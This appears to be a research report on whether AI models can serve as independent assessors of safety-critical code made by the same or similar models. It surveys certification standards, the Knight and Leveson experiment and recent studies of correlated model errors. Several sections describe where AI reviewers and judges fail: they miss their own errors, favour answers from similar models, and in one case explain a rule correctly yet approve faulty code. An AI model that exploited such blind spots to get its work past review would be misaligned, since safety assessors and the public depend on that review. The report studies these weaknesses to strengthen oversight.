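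IEC 61508 quantifies shared causes of hardware failure with a common-cause factor, β, which is the share of a component's dangerous failures that would also affect its duplicate. Suppose each of two pressure sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not working when needed. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million demands. With a β of 5%, shared failures alone would disable both 50 times in a million, fifty times as often. Engineers estimate β with a scored questionnaire in Part 6, which gives credit for measures such as having different people design the channels without communicating. The standard therefore treats designers as a possible common cause, but it uses this to rate the hardware, not the assessor.

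In aviation, DO-178C covers the use of several programs for one function. Its contents list, as the FAA reproduces it, has sections on "multiple-version dissimilar software" and on the independence of such versions. Using different teams, programming languages or compilers can keep the versions from sharing some errors. But an error in work finished before the versions separate, such as their shared requirements, can still end up in all of them. The standard also says that engineers usually can't measure how much protection the differences give, and it treats dissimilar versions mainly as an addition to ordinary verification.

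ARP4754, the aviation guideline for developing whole systems, lets a project use less rigour where items are independent, much as ISO 26262 does. EASA names the current edition, ARP4754B, as an example of a structured approach to development assurance. If two items would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, a project can sometimes develop both to Level B instead of Level A. It must first show that the functions and the items differ enough to make a common error unlikely.

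These rules all require a technical argument before a project may count two components as independent. To count two people as independent, the project only has to show who wrote the work and who reports to whom. The main exception is FAQ D.7 in DO-330, which calls for avoiding common causes between tools.

### Code and tests from one design model

The closest precedent for using the same AI model as designer and assessor comes from model-based development. In that field, a "model" is a diagram or formal description of the software's behaviour, made in a tool such as Simulink or SCADE. One tool can generate the code from this model, and another can generate tests from it.

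A proposed EASA memorandum for projects under DO-178B covers such models. If a model contains enough detail to produce source code directly, EASA will treat it as a software design, whatever the applicant calls it. Because a design has to be checked against higher-level requirements, the applicant must name a set that describes what the model should do. These requirements should be "developed and stated in a different manner" from the model.

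In the memorandum, EASA also objected that some applicants had merged high-level and low-level requirements into one document. This made it hard to trace one level to the other and to verify either properly, and it raised the risk of undetected errors. The same problem would arise if a model could serve as its own requirement, because nobody could then check whether the model makes the software do what it should. For structural coverage, EASA similarly wants test cases to come from the requirements and rejects module tests that engineers derive from the structure of the code.

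Suppose an engineer draws the torque function's timer as a diagram and wrongly adds an arrow that resets it after one low reading. The code generator translates the diagram correctly. The test generator reads the same diagram and produces a test with one low reading between two overloads, whose expected result is that the power stays on. The code passes, and the tests may well cover every branch. This testing shows only that the code matches the diagram, which is useful if the code generator has a bug. It can't reveal that the diagram contradicts the requirement, because the expected result came from the diagram.

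Toolmakers and researchers have built their workflows around this limit. AIT's *Get Confidence In Generated Code* describes back-to-back testing, in which engineers check the translation from model to code by running identical inputs through the simulated model and the generated code and comparing the results. The workflow in MathWorks' *Qualified Test Generation* starts with test cases that check the model against the high-level requirements, reruns them on the code, and generates tests from the model only for the low-level requirements that these cases miss. Ansys says that users of its SCADE tool cover the whole model with tests based on the high-level requirements, but concedes that writing them by hand takes a lot of effort.

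EASA's memoranda aren't binding, and the current approach no longer includes the section on models. *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), the proposed second issue for projects under DO-178C, drops the section because DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, now covers the subject.

The precedent fits AI tools well in one respect, because a foundation model's misreading, like the wrong arrow, can shape both the code and the tests. In the torque project, the assessor wrote its tests from the requirement, so the project formally followed the rule, but the same foundation model interpreted the requirement both times. An engineer can find the wrong arrow by checking the diagram, but no document shows how a foundation model has interpreted a sentence.

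A test generator copies every error in the diagram, but an assessor that uses the same model as the designer may read a requirement correctly when the designer misread it, and so catch the error. By EASA's reasoning, a project could still give its tests some credit for finding coding slips. To get credit for finding misreadings, it would need someone or something else to work out the expected results.

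### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1980s, supporters of N-version programming had reason to care how often separate authors make the same mistake. In this method, several teams write the same program and the system follows the majority. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 already ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs disagreed for too long. The reliability calculations for such systems assumed that independently written programs fail independently.

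In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had cleared of ambiguities. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could use any reference books but were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the set was different for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same errors from all of them.

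Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

Two or more programs nevertheless failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which rules out chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

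Individual pairs of programs show the effect more clearly. One program, written at Irvine, failed on 427 of the million inputs, or 0.04%. Another, written thousands of kilometres away in Virginia, failed on 71, and the Irvine program failed on all 71 of those too. Despite its low failure rate, the Irvine program would have been worthless as a check on this Virginia program.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. Separation did not stop the common errors, which matters for the rules on independent organisations. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of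 180 degrees and forgot that the angle can also be zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. The programmers had found the same things hard, and they gave very similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

Knight and Leveson acknowledge most of the result's limits. The experiment covered one problem, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside university. However, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer still shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that they had examined one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures, and that critics had misdescribed their work. They had never claimed that using several versions is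 useless.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about AI assessors, because the students wrote programs and did not review each other's. It applies most directly to an assessor that works out expected test results, since that is close to writing the program again, and less directly to one that reads finished code.

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people have started to experiment with many implementations of one specification. Whether this protects against errors depends on whether the implementations fail independently.

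### Why two independent checks can fail together

The students worked independently, but their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. They imagine the whole population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of their programs that would fail on it, so harder inputs have a higher θ.

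Pick two programs at random. On a given input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x) times θ(x). The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the answer that independence would give. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Neither coin influences the other, and the extra percentage point comes entirely from the changing conditions.

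The effect can be large when failures are rare. In one of their invented examples, each program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. With their assumed spread of difficulty, reaching that rate takes 17 programs.

An AI designer and an AI assessor do different jobs, so their failures need separate functions. Let d(x) be the chance that the designer makes an error on item x, such as a low-level requirement, and m(x) the chance that the assessor would miss it. An error escapes when both happen, so if the two work separately on each item, the escape rate is the average of d(x) × m(x) across items.

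Call the averages D and M, and write d(x) = D + a(x) and m(x) = M + b(x), where a and b are the deviations from the average on each item. Multiplying out gives DM + D·b(x) + M·a(x) + a(x)·b(x). Deviations from an average cancel out over all items, so the two middle terms disappear. What remains is:

escape rate = D × M + average of a(x) × b(x)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the assessor tends to miss errors on the same items where the designer tends to make them.

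In a hypothetical case, the designer errs on 2% of items and the assessor misses 10% of errors in general. If the two were independent, 0.2% of items would contain an undetected error. If the assessor instead missed 60% of the errors this designer makes, 1.2% of items would contain one, six times as many. The covariance is the difference, one percentage point.

An assessor can miss 10% of errors spread evenly across all items but 60% of the designer's errors, if the designer's errors fall on the items the assessor finds hard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are hard. If someone planted one error in each of the 1,000 items, the assessor would miss 60 of the errors in the hard items and 40 of those in the other 900, or 10% overall. But the designer makes all 20 of its errors on the hard items, and the assessor misses 12 of them, or 60%.

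A test with planted errors would therefore have given a true but misleading figure. The figure a project needs is the conditional miss rate, 60% here, because the escape rate is simply the designer's error rate multiplied by it. That holds by definition, even if the assessor is also swayed by a comment in the designer's code, which the calculation with d(x) and m(x) leaves out. The conditional miss rate can also change which assessor is the better choice:

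| Hypothetical assessor | Errors missed in general | This designer's errors missed | Errors that escape per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assessor with independent failures | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| Same-model assessor | 10% | 60% | 12 |
| Human colleague | 40% | 40% | 8 |

The colleague is four times worse than the same-model assessor on planted errors and still lets fewer real ones through.

Running the same-model assessor several times might not close the gap. Eckhardt and Lee show that where more than half of the programs fail on an input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each run has a 60% chance of missing an error, the majority of three runs will miss it about 65% of the time. Stopping the release if any run objects would cut this to about 22%, but would cause more false alarms. That reduction depends on the misses varying from run to run. If the assessor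 misses the same 60% of errors every time, the conditional miss rate stays at 60% however often the team runs it.

Testing can also change the mix of errors. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes unique to one version and leave those that several versions share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. An AI assessor usually sees code that has already passed some checks, so the errors that remain could be the ones it shares with the designer.

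### Human reviewers share their training too

Defenders of same-model assessors can reply that the standards have never required failure independence from people. Under DO-178C, two engineers who learned from the same textbooks may review each other's code, even though Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed that people share blind spots. If the standards accept this in people, rejecting an AI assessor for the same fault seems unfair.

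Nobody can reasonably demand zero overlap in errors, because human reviewers would fail that test too, and at very low failure rates nobody could run it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independent failure at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

But the amount of overlap still matters, and the published results of the 1986 experiment allow a rough estimate of it for people. When one of the 27 programs failed on an input, another chosen at random also failed on it about 1.8% of the time on average. The average failure rate was only 0.07%, so the failures were clearly dependent. Yet in the other 98% of cases the second program gave the right answer and would have exposed the first program's failure. Some pairs were much worse than average, such as two programs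 with 71 failures in common, and a single poor program accounts for half of all the failures. Even so, a second human author was a valuable check. A same-model assessor with a conditional miss rate of 60% would be a much weaker one, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how much the errors of AI models overlap.

Two copies of a model also probably overlap more than two people do. The engineers share textbooks, but one of them may have spent a year diagnosing a noisy sensor on another project. Two sessions of one model have the same training and differ only in their instructions, their documents and the randomness of their output. A company can vary the instructions and documents, which may help, but this creates a smaller difference than separate careers do.

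The overlap is more serious when many companies use the same model. An engineer's misunderstanding of how to treat a single low reading stays in the projects that engineer works on, but if a widely used foundation model makes the same mistake, the same faulty timer can appear at many companies, each with an AI review that approved it. However, a company that discovers the model's mistake can warn every other user, whereas nobody can find all the engineers who share a misconception.

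The reply also makes the wrong comparison, between two people and two copies of a model. A project that already uses an AI designer is choosing who should check the AI's work. Its options include the model itself and an engineer, who learned about sensors in a different way. Even if two engineers overlapped as much as two copies of the model do, that would not justify replacing the engineer who reviews the model's code. Replacing the engineer would require evidence that the same-model assessor misses no more of the designer's actual errors than the engineer does. A requirement that is ambiguous enough could still mislead both of them.

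## How often do AI designers and AI assessors make the same errors?

AI models make the same errors much more often than they would by chance, and the overlap is largest between copies of one model. Using another vendor's model reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. Models vary widely in the share of their own errors they miss when reviewing their work. In one 2026 experiment, one model caught all of its own errors and another caught none.

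Nobody appears to have measured how often AI designers and AI assessors make the same errors on safety software. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses exam questions, programming puzzles and planted errors. Some studies count how often two models give the same wrong answer or write programs that fail the same tests, and a few check whether a reviewer repairs faulty code.

### Agreement corrected for chance

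Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. To see whether they share errors, researchers subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

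Suppose two models each decide whether the power should go off for the same 1,000 torque signals, and each is wrong on 100 of them. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 810 signals and both wrong on about 10, so they would agree on about 820. If both are instead wrong on the same 60 signals, both are right on 860 and they agree on 920. Shared errors are then about six times as common as they would be under independence, although raw agreement is only ten percentage points higher. The score is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 means the models agree only as often as independent ones would and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same signals.

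Goel and colleagues adapted the measure to multiple-choice questions, where two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. Their version counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. The torque test has only two possible results, power on or power off, so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

A score like this can be low even when the assessor misses most of the designer's errors, if the designer is much more accurate than the assessor. For example, if a designer errs on 20 of 1,000 items and an assessor errs on 100, including 12 of the designer's 20, the assessor misses 60% of the designer's errors, but the score is only about 0.17. Even if the assessor missed all 20, the score would be about 0.31. Published scores help to compare pairs of models, but a project that wants the conditional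 miss rate has to count the designer's errors that the assessor misses.

### The same model in a fresh session

Models are worse at correcting an error in their own answer than one in the user's text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 open models the same wrong answers, once as text from the user and once as text the model had already produced. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%. For example, a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's text but only 28 of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models were mostly able to make the correction but had failed to start.

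This is a good reason to run an AI assessor in a fresh session, where the code is presented as someone else's work. But Tsui also tested errors that the models had made themselves, in mathematics and factual questions, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these even when they were presented as the user's text. Models can often recognise a planted error, but many of their natural errors probably involve things they would also get wrong when checking.

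Taken at face value, Tsui's figures imply a conditional miss rate of about 90% or more for a same-model assessor. They probably overstate the problem for current tools, because Tsui tested 14 non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem at length, and limited their output to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* found little benefit from the fresh session itself. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and 150 errors were then planted in them. The same model found 27% of the errors in a fresh session and 28% in the session that had produced the work, with somewhat fewer false alarms in the fresh one. The evidence is weak because the paper has one author and no peer review, and its records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output. According to its logs, the reviewing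 model also planted the errors, so they may not resemble its natural errors.

The strongest evidence for same-model review comes from Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each write programs for 116 recent competition problems, then review their own programs and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem statement but could not run the code, and it submitted either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests determined which programs worked.

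| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs before review | Repaired | Still failing | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 12 (36%) | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 26 | 7 (21%) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 7 (70%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 7 (70%) | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own failing programs, and its pass rate rose from 72% to 84%. It had made these errors minutes earlier, so a second look by the same model can clearly help. Claude's review of its own work did not raise its pass rate, because it broke as many programs as it repaired. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude had already caught the easier errors while writing, since it spent more than twice as long on each first draft.

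The "still failing" column only approximates the conditional miss rate. A reviewer may notice a fault but repair it badly, so the true miss rate may be lower. Each 70% figure comes from ten programs and is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 93%.

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models that convert old code from Python 2 to Python 3 and then judge whether its meaning stayed the same. Overall, the reviews caught about 68% of the silent changes in meaning, but results varied widely between models. The model that altered the most code caught every one of its changes, while another, which altered a moderate amount, caught none.

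In one review, the model that caught none correctly explained that dividing one whole number by another drops the remainder in Python 2 but gives a fraction in Python 3. It then concluded that the converted code behaved the same. In the torque project, the equivalent would be a review that quotes the rule about single low readings and still passes the faulty timer. Someone skimming that review could miss the wrong verdict because the rule is quoted accurately.

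### Different models from one vendor

A company might avoid having a model assess its own work by choosing another model from the same vendor as the assessor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the most data on how often different models make the same errors. It uses two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions and the other with 71 models and about 14,000. For each pair of models, it reports how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

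On the larger leaderboard, pairs agreed on 42% of these questions, compared with 13% for random choice. On the smaller one they agreed on 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. After allowing for accuracy, pairs from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. Sharing a base architecture added a further 8 points on the larger leaderboard.

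Some related models are nearly copies of each other. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which also handles images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. A different product name is therefore weak evidence that an AI assessor will make different errors from the AI designer, and a project would need to know how the vendor derived one model from the other.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. The judges marked wrong answers as correct when they matched their own, which inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own vendor. Goel and colleagues ran a similar test with nine judges and 39 models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).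 Judges still favoured similar models after the analysis controlled for accuracy. Similarity seems to matter, not only a shared vendor.

None of the review experiments had a model check a related model's code. The closest evidence on programs comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent products, running 23 models in total, wrote the missile-launch program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 admission tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

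Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Twenty-seven programs never failed. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of the other 21 and found that 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent product (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different products (55%). An agent product corresponds roughly to a vendor, but the same-product pairs include both sibling models and one model writing in two languages.

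### Models from different vendors

The small gap between 65% and 55% means that changing the vendor did not prevent most of the shared failures in that experiment. Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the program's 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs, written by agents from several vendors, calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle will hold them when they form a wide, flat triangle.

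However, none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so checking against one of them would have exposed every failure in the other programs. Ron and colleagues also took the majority result from every possible group of three programs, which cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

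A broader experiment gives a clearer measure of how much independence a second model adds. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 competition problems in five programming languages. They compared the reliability gained from a majority vote among three programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The vote achieved 27% of the expected gain when one model wrote all three programs and 44% when at least two models were involved. Some of the mixed groups paired models from the same vendor, so the 44% doesn't measure the gain from using different vendors alone.

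Nogueira and colleagues also varied the instructions, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution. This made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. A company that builds its designer and assessor on the same model will therefore probably gain little independence by giving them different prompts. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs with quite different patterns of failed tests often contained the same underlying fault.

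Evidence on reviewers partly supports the same conclusion. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two sessions of the same model shared 52% of their findings, while that model shared 46% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 37% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, against 43% for two reviews by the original model. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from using a stronger reviewer than from using a different one.

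A weaker reviewer from another vendor can be worse than the designer's own model. Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 20% to 24% of the planted errors, while the model that had written the work found 27%. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's programs and broke 13. An AI assessor that only reports problems can't break code, but the same tendency would appear as false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tended to criticise correct code when judging whether it met its requirements, which is the task that DO-178C sets for a code reviewer. More elaborate instructions could make this tendency worse.

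Requiring the assessor to come from another vendor is therefore only a rough substitute for measuring what the assessor misses. The rule would have helped with GPT-5.5's programs, which Claude repaired more often than GPT-5.5 did (26 against 21), but it would have made results worse for Claude's programs.

### Does the overlap grow as models improve?

On exam questions, more accurate models make the same errors more often. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy influenced this more than the vendor did on their smaller leaderboard. In their regression, when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both are average. Being from the same company adds only 2 points. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models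 in its group from other developers. The chance-corrected score for error similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite with code. The strongest models had the most distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that weaker models shared. The study's overlap score is 0 when two programs fail together only as often as chance predicts. It was 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 2.40 for two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2.

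The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether programs failed the same tests. The maximum score on the second kind of measure is also lower when one program fails far fewer tests than the other. With ten tests, a program that fails one and a program that fails five score at most 1, which happens when they share the single failure, while two programs that fail the same five tests score 3. This could explain some of the apparent distinctiveness of strong models.

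When the designer and assessor are the same model, the more relevant finding is that programs from one strong model still failed many of the same tests. The gap between GPT-OSS's similarity to itself and its similarity to other models was especially wide on edge cases. So as a model gets better at design, it may become less similar to other models without becoming a better check on its own work.

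Improving the models can still reduce the number of errors that reach the product, because a better designer makes fewer errors. After reviewing its own work, GPT-5.5 left 12 of its original failures unrepaired among 116 programs. Claude left 7, even though it repaired a much smaller share of its failures. A project that chose models only by their conditional miss rate would use GPT-5.5 in both roles and end up with more faulty programs.

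The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and most of the leaderboard models are much older. Results differ so much between models that one version's figures do not reliably predict the next version's.

### Language models as judges of safety evidence

Functional safety assessors judge the reasoning in a safety case, known as the assurance argument, as well as the code. Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA's Langley Research Center, had noticed growing enthusiasm for AI in certification, including an FAA roadmap that expected AI to generate supporting documents. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they examined whether there was any science behind it.

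Parasoft, a vendor of software testing tools, says the NASA report warned against using language models to draft compliance evidence. Parasoft promotes such drafting, provided that the models draw only on verifiable sources, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the warning.

Other researchers have proposed using language models for the narrower task of finding "defeaters", objections that could undermine a claim in a safety case. This use is easier to defend because a good objection may reveal a gap and an expert can discard a bad one with little effort. But a list of objections doesn't show that the rest of the argument is sound, and a functional safety assessor has to decide whether it is.

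Nobody appears to have published a conditional miss rate for language models that judge the safety cases of real projects. This rate would be harder to measure than the one for code. Xiang and colleagues could run hidden tests to find out which programs were wrong, but experts have to identify the flaws in a safety argument, and they may disagree. The bias that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found in AI judges is a particular concern here. If one model drafts the safety case and a similar one assesses it, the assessor may accept an argument because it would have made the same one, and there will be no failed test to expose the problem.

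### What carries over to safety software

None of these studies used software developed to DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. Ron and colleagues came closest by using a missile-launch specification, but their agents worked from one document, without the plans, reviews and staged requirements of a certified project. The specification is also decades old, so the models' training data may have included it or its solutions.

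The direction of the results should carry over, because copies of one model share more failures than different models do across several kinds of task and measures. Nogueira and colleagues argue that competition problems are a favourable case for independent failure, because they are short and have a single correct behaviour. If programs don't fail independently on these problems, they are unlikely to do so in a large system with ambiguous requirements.

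These percentages probably do not apply to certified projects. Such projects divide their requirements into small pieces, which may make each one easier for both the designer and the assessor. But the assessor receives code that has already passed other checks. Claude failed to repair seven of its ten faulty programs, which suggests that an assessor using the same model as the designer might do poorly on the errors that remain.

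Nogueira and colleagues tested ordinary inputs separately from edge cases, such as values at the limits of what the problem allowed. The average overlap score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. The timer error in the torque code also involves an edge case, a single low reading during an overload, and safety requirements contain many edge cases.

The programming experiments also assumed their specifications were correct and counted a program as correct if it matched a reference. They therefore don't show whether an assessor using the same model as the designer would notice an error in the requirements.

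## What have EASA and other bodies said about learned tools?

EASA's position on AI tools resembles the existing rule in DO-178C. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if an organisation relies on that output without such a check. EASA set this out in one paragraph of a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference in September 2026. The paper does not discuss using an AI as the verifier, or two tools built on the same foundation model.

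Most of the other new rules and drafts from EASA and the standards committees cover AI that becomes part of an aircraft or a car.

### AI in the product and AI in the engineering office

Suppose the motor in the torque example has no torque sensor, and a small neural network estimates the torque from the motor's current instead. The network runs in service and has to handle whatever temperatures and loads occur there. Its makers need evidence about the training data, the conditions in which the network works, and how the system will detect when the network is outside those conditions.

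A language model that writes or reviews the timer code has no further influence once the code is finished. The result is ordinary software, which an engineer can read and test before anyone uses the motor. This use requires evidence that a person, or a tool shown to be trustworthy, checked the code.

In the September paper, EASA (2026) similarly distinguishes AI-based systems, which support operations or human decisions, from AI-based tools, which find patterns in large data sets, prioritize safety information or help to identify new risks. The tool examples are closer to the work of an airline's safety office than to that of a software team.

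Some uses fall between the two. Issue 02 (March 2024) of the Concept Paper, EASA's evolving guidance on AI, includes worked cases for a visual landing guidance system and an automatic taxiing system, which are clearly parts of an aircraft. It also covers software that looks for damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images during maintenance. That software is not on board, but a mechanic may release an aircraft because of its result, much as an engineer may release code because of an AI review.

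Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept only applications whose AI parts contain no items at development assurance levels A or B, and it allows no reduction of the level for items inside those parts. EASA intends to revisit the limit once it has more experience. For now, a neural network that estimates torque in a Level A actuator would be unacceptable. But the limit does not cover a language model that writes the conventional timer code for the same actuator, because that model is not in the aircraft. DO-178C and its tool qualification rules are the main safeguard for that code.

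### EASA's strand of work on AI tools

EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0, published in May 2023, sorts AI into three levels by how much control people hand over to it. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it cooperates with a person and can take some actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no real-time human intervention.

Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, divide the roadmap's current phase (2024 to 2027) into three strands: further exploration through the Concept Paper, rulemaking, and "trustworthy AI tools". So EASA treats tools separately and does not expect the rules for AI in products to cover them automatically. The slides name the tools strand but do not describe it.

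There are few public signs of progress. EASA announced a discussion panel on "AI-based operational tools" for its AI conference in August 2025. That description would fit an airline's planning software better than an AI code reviewer.

Issue 02 of the Concept Paper contains one requirement on engineering tools. The company must document what credit it wants to claim from the environment in which it trains a model, and must qualify that environment accordingly. This extends tool qualification to the software that produces a neural network. The requirement covers conventional tools used to build an AI, not AI tools used to assess other things.

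A remark about human teamwork in the same document is more useful for judging AI assessors. EASA lists paired controllers and maintenance sign-off as ways to reduce errors. It warns that replacing one of the people with an AI requires a review of the procedures to ensure "at least the same level of effectiveness as with two human team members". Issue 02 is non-binding guidance, and the passage concerns people who operate an AI-based system, but the benchmark carries over well to engineering. For the torque code, it would mean comparing how many of the programmer's errors get through when the programmer works with the AI assessor and when the programmer works with a colleague.

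### The proposed regulation

The rulemaking strand is task RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide it into four parts: a general framework, generic guidance to go with it, changes to the rules for the aviation domains named in the AI Act, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes. The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and its Article 108 links its requirements for high-risk systems to the aviation rules.

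EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a draft for comment, and this one contains no binding rules. EASA says it proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and should maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, with generative AI to follow later. AI designers and AI assessors are usually generative models, so this proposal would not cover most of them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that EASA wants to limit how critical the first applications are and to exclude safety-related systems that keep learning in service.

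AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual domains. The regulations EASA intends to amend include the one on initial airworthiness, which governs companies that design aircraft. The terms of reference list those companies among the affected parties. If EASA decides to write rules for AI in engineering work, the second proposal would be a natural place for them, but the terms of reference do not commit it to writing such rules.

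### Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper

EASA released Proposed Issue 03, also a draft, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last Concept Paper planned under the current roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit base of knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

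According to mefby's blog post on the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft brings large language models into scope and cautiously allows off-the-shelf models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. This is a secondary account, but it matters to companies that rent a foundation model from a vendor, because they can't produce the usual evidence about how the vendor trained it. The condition appears to apply to models inside an AI-based system, so a company can't assume that EASA would accept the same evidence for a tool.

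mefby also describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the watching that a human would otherwise do. So the draft, on this account, already contemplates a machine in the role of a human overseer, provided the machine is independent. How EASA will judge that independence could matter well beyond the cockpit. If it accepted an overseer built on the same model as the system it oversees, applicants with same-model assessors would soon cite the precedent.

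### What "fully and independently verified" means

EASA submitted the September 2026 paper to a conference of Asia-Pacific directors general of civil aviation in Kuala Lumpur. It described the paper as a contribution to international exchange and wrote that other authorities need not copy its model unchanged. The paper has no legal force, but it is EASA's clearest recent statement on AI tools.

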